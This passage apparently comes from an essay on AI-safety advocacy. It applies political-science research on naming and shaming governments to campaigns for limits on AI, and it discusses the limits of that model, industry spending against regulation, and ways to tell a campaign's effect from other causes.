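Both weapons campaigns relied on shaming governments that held out. Political scientists have tested statistically whether shaming works, mostly by studying governments that torture or kill their own people.

Emilie Hafner-Burton examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 in *Sticks and Stones* (2008). She recorded when the UN Commission on Human Rights, Amnesty International or the Western news media had criticised a government, and used regression models to compare what happened afterwards, allowing for other influences on repression. Criticised governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections. They rarely stopped political terror, such as killings and torture, and sometimes increased it. She suggested that some governments cannot control their police and soldiers, while others use violence to offset the freedoms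 they have granted.

Amanda Murdie and David Davis were more optimistic in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012). They used news reports from 1992 to 2004 to identify criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations, and compared it with later scores for torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. Governments tended to improve when human rights groups were also active inside the country, or when other states and international bodies added pressure, but criticism alone was not enough.

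These results can be reconciled fairly easily. Suppose that campaigners shame 90 governments. Thirty face local activists and foreign pressure, and their scores improve by two points. The other sixty face neither, and their scores get worse by one point. The average change is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that shaming doesn't work. Murdie and Davis looked for the conditions under which shaming works. The two studies also covered different years, counted different critics and used different measures of abuse, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with shaming.

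Neither study can fully separate the effect of criticism from the conditions that prompted it, because activists criticise governments that are already getting worse.

These findings are only hypotheses when applied to AI. Researchers who study repression can compare well over a hundred governments, while only a few companies and countries build frontier models. A government that tortures may also fear losing power if it stops, whereas an AI developer mainly fears losing a race. But Hafner-Burton's finding about offsetting should still worry campaigners, because a company could publish better safety reports while training a more dangerous model. Murdie and Davis's result suggests that shaming is more likely to work in the United States, where campaigners can organise, than in China.

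### The information paradox

Sikkink's information paradox, in which activists who document abuse well can make their own work look useless, also affects these studies. In her chapter of the book edited by Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, she traces the problem to the scores used to measure repression. Researchers produce the two most popular sets of scores by reading the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and rating each country. Those reports have become longer and better informed, and their writers now count more kinds of abuse.

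In Brazil, for example, a military government ruled from 1964 to 1985, and almost 2,000 people later testified in military courts that interrogators had tortured them. Yet on one scale, where 5 is the worst score, Brazil averages 3 for the 1970s and 1980s and 4 for the democratic period from 1990 to 2013. Few experts on Brazil would agree that the democratic period was worse. The early reports dealt mainly with political prisoners, while later ones added police killings of criminal suspects and murders by landowners' gunmen, which nobody had counted systematically before. Sikkink admits that nobody knows whether Brazil's police kill more people now than they did in the 1970s.

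The other scale doesn't register a drop in killings until a country has fewer than fifty a year, so a fall from 200 to 80 leaves the score unchanged.

In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss partly remedied this by combining the scores with lists of particular events in a statistical model that allowed the standard of judgement to change over time. Some earlier studies had linked joining the UN torture convention with more torture, but in Fariss's model, countries that joined tended to improve.

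AI campaigners should expect the same trouble with incident reports. For example, the public might hear about 10 of the 100 serious incidents AI systems cause one year, and 40 of the 50 they cause the next. Reported incidents would quadruple while actual incidents halved. Researchers could reduce the distortion by applying the same definition to old and new records. Campaigners would also have to avoid citing a rise in reports as proof of growing danger in one speech and as proof of better reporting in the next.

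For landmines, the fall in casualties is believable. The Landmine Monitor recorded more than 9,000 casualties for 1999 and fewer than 4,000 for 2013, even though its researchers were probably finding a larger share of them by then. Wars in countries such as Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar have since pushed the number up again.

Sikkink advises human rights groups to rely less on naming and shaming and more on leverage, and to stop assuming that "producing another report" will solve every problem. Her advice applies at least as well to AI, where campaigners already have many reports and hardly any leverage.

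### Criticism of the four-tactic model

All four tactics work best where people can organise, publish and criticise those in power. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito write that the Chinese state keeps a sixth of the world's population out of international campaigns and stops those campaigns from reaching targets inside China. Other governments are becoming more restrictive too. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reports that 130 countries have restricted NGOs' access to foreign funding. Chinese scientists have signed calls for red lines, which may influence officials privately, but nobody can run a public campaign against a Chinese developer like the one PauseAI ran against Google DeepMind.

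Critics also doubt that the members of a network have equal influence. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which issues a network takes up. Autonomous weapons are one of her cases. In 2009, academics founded a group to oppose them, but it made little progress until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012.

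Funders also influence campaigns. According to Hall and colleagues, NGOs that compete for money spend more time on administration and tend to moderate their demands. AI campaigns may instead rely too much on one well-funded group. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, so it can ask for a ban that most donors would consider extreme. But it organised three of the main open letters, and its staff also speak in favour of a treaty at the Geneva weapons talks. If it changed its mind or lost its reputation, several campaigns would suffer at once.

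The model also leaves out some of what advocates now do. Hall and colleagues describe human rights lawyers who bypass governments and help write the rules by working informally with the independent experts who interpret UN treaties, some of whom they already know. AI campaigners could do something similar with the people who draft safety standards, though outsiders would struggle to see who had influenced what.

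### How opponents of AI limits use the same tactics

Opponents of prohibition can use the four tactics as readily as its supporters can. Hall and colleagues note that conservative groups have copied the methods of progressive ones. CitizenGo, which campaigns against abortion and gay rights, now has 18 million members. The AI industry and its political allies have learned the same methods.

Opponents of AI restrictions supply information about jobs, medical advances and China's progress. They also use symbols, above all the image of a race that America must win. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulation through "fear-mongering", which presented the people giving warnings as the wrongdoers.

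Opponents have far more material leverage than campaigners. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the start of 2026. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year. Together, these sums are more than nine times the $20 million that Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action wants regulation rather than a ban.

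One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Whatever effect the spending had on his campaign, it showed other legislators that they might also be targeted if they sponsored such a bill.

Companies spend less on lobbying than on elections. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they overstate spending against AI limits. Election totals can overstate it too. ABC News put Elon Musk's spending on the 2026 midterms at nearly $500 million, but he has many political interests besides his AI company.

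The federal government has also used leverage against limits on AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

Opponents of a treaty can also use accountability politics. At the Geneva talks, Russia appealed to the consensus rule that every member had accepted, so supporters of a treaty had little basis for objecting. JURIST reports that Russia also cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

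### Telling a campaign's effect from other causes

If a government announces compulsory testing of frontier models a year after campaigners began asking it for a ban, the campaigners will want to claim some credit. But at least three other explanations for the announcement are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
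| The campaign persuaded officials | Officials repeat its wording or cite its briefings, and legislators it briefed move before others do |
| An event alarmed them | The decision follows the event closely, and governments that no campaign had approached react too |
| Rival lobbying shaped the result | Drafts become weaker after meetings with industry, and the final text resembles industry's proposals |
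| Companies changed their minds | Firms drop their objections before the government acts, and internal records give their own reasons |

Several explanations can be true at once, as with the world leaders' call of September 2026. Campaigners probably helped put the subject on the leaders' agenda, but the case that they shaped the call's content is weak, because leading companies already accepted the testing it requested.

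An experiment would give better evidence. In a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. ControlAI, which briefs legislators one at a time, could measure the effect of its briefings by choosing the order at random. If it briefed 100 of 200 legislators first, and three months later 18 of them and 6 of the others supported a ban, it could attribute about 12 supporters to the briefings, rather than all 18. The true effect could be larger, because briefed legislators may talk to the others.

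No experiment of this kind can explain a decision by one company. To explain Anthropic's training delay of November 2026, an investigator would want to know when the company first discussed a delay and whether anyone mentioned public pressure. If the discussion began before Jacob Coxon resigned in September, his warning can't have started it, but the warning might have hurried the decision.

Harm that hasn't happened is even harder to explain. According to activists cited by ABC News, armies have used drones that strike without human control in a few places but have not deployed them widely. Commanders may be cautious because of thirteen years of campaigning or because the technology is unreliable. If the technology is the reason, their caution will end when the drones improve.
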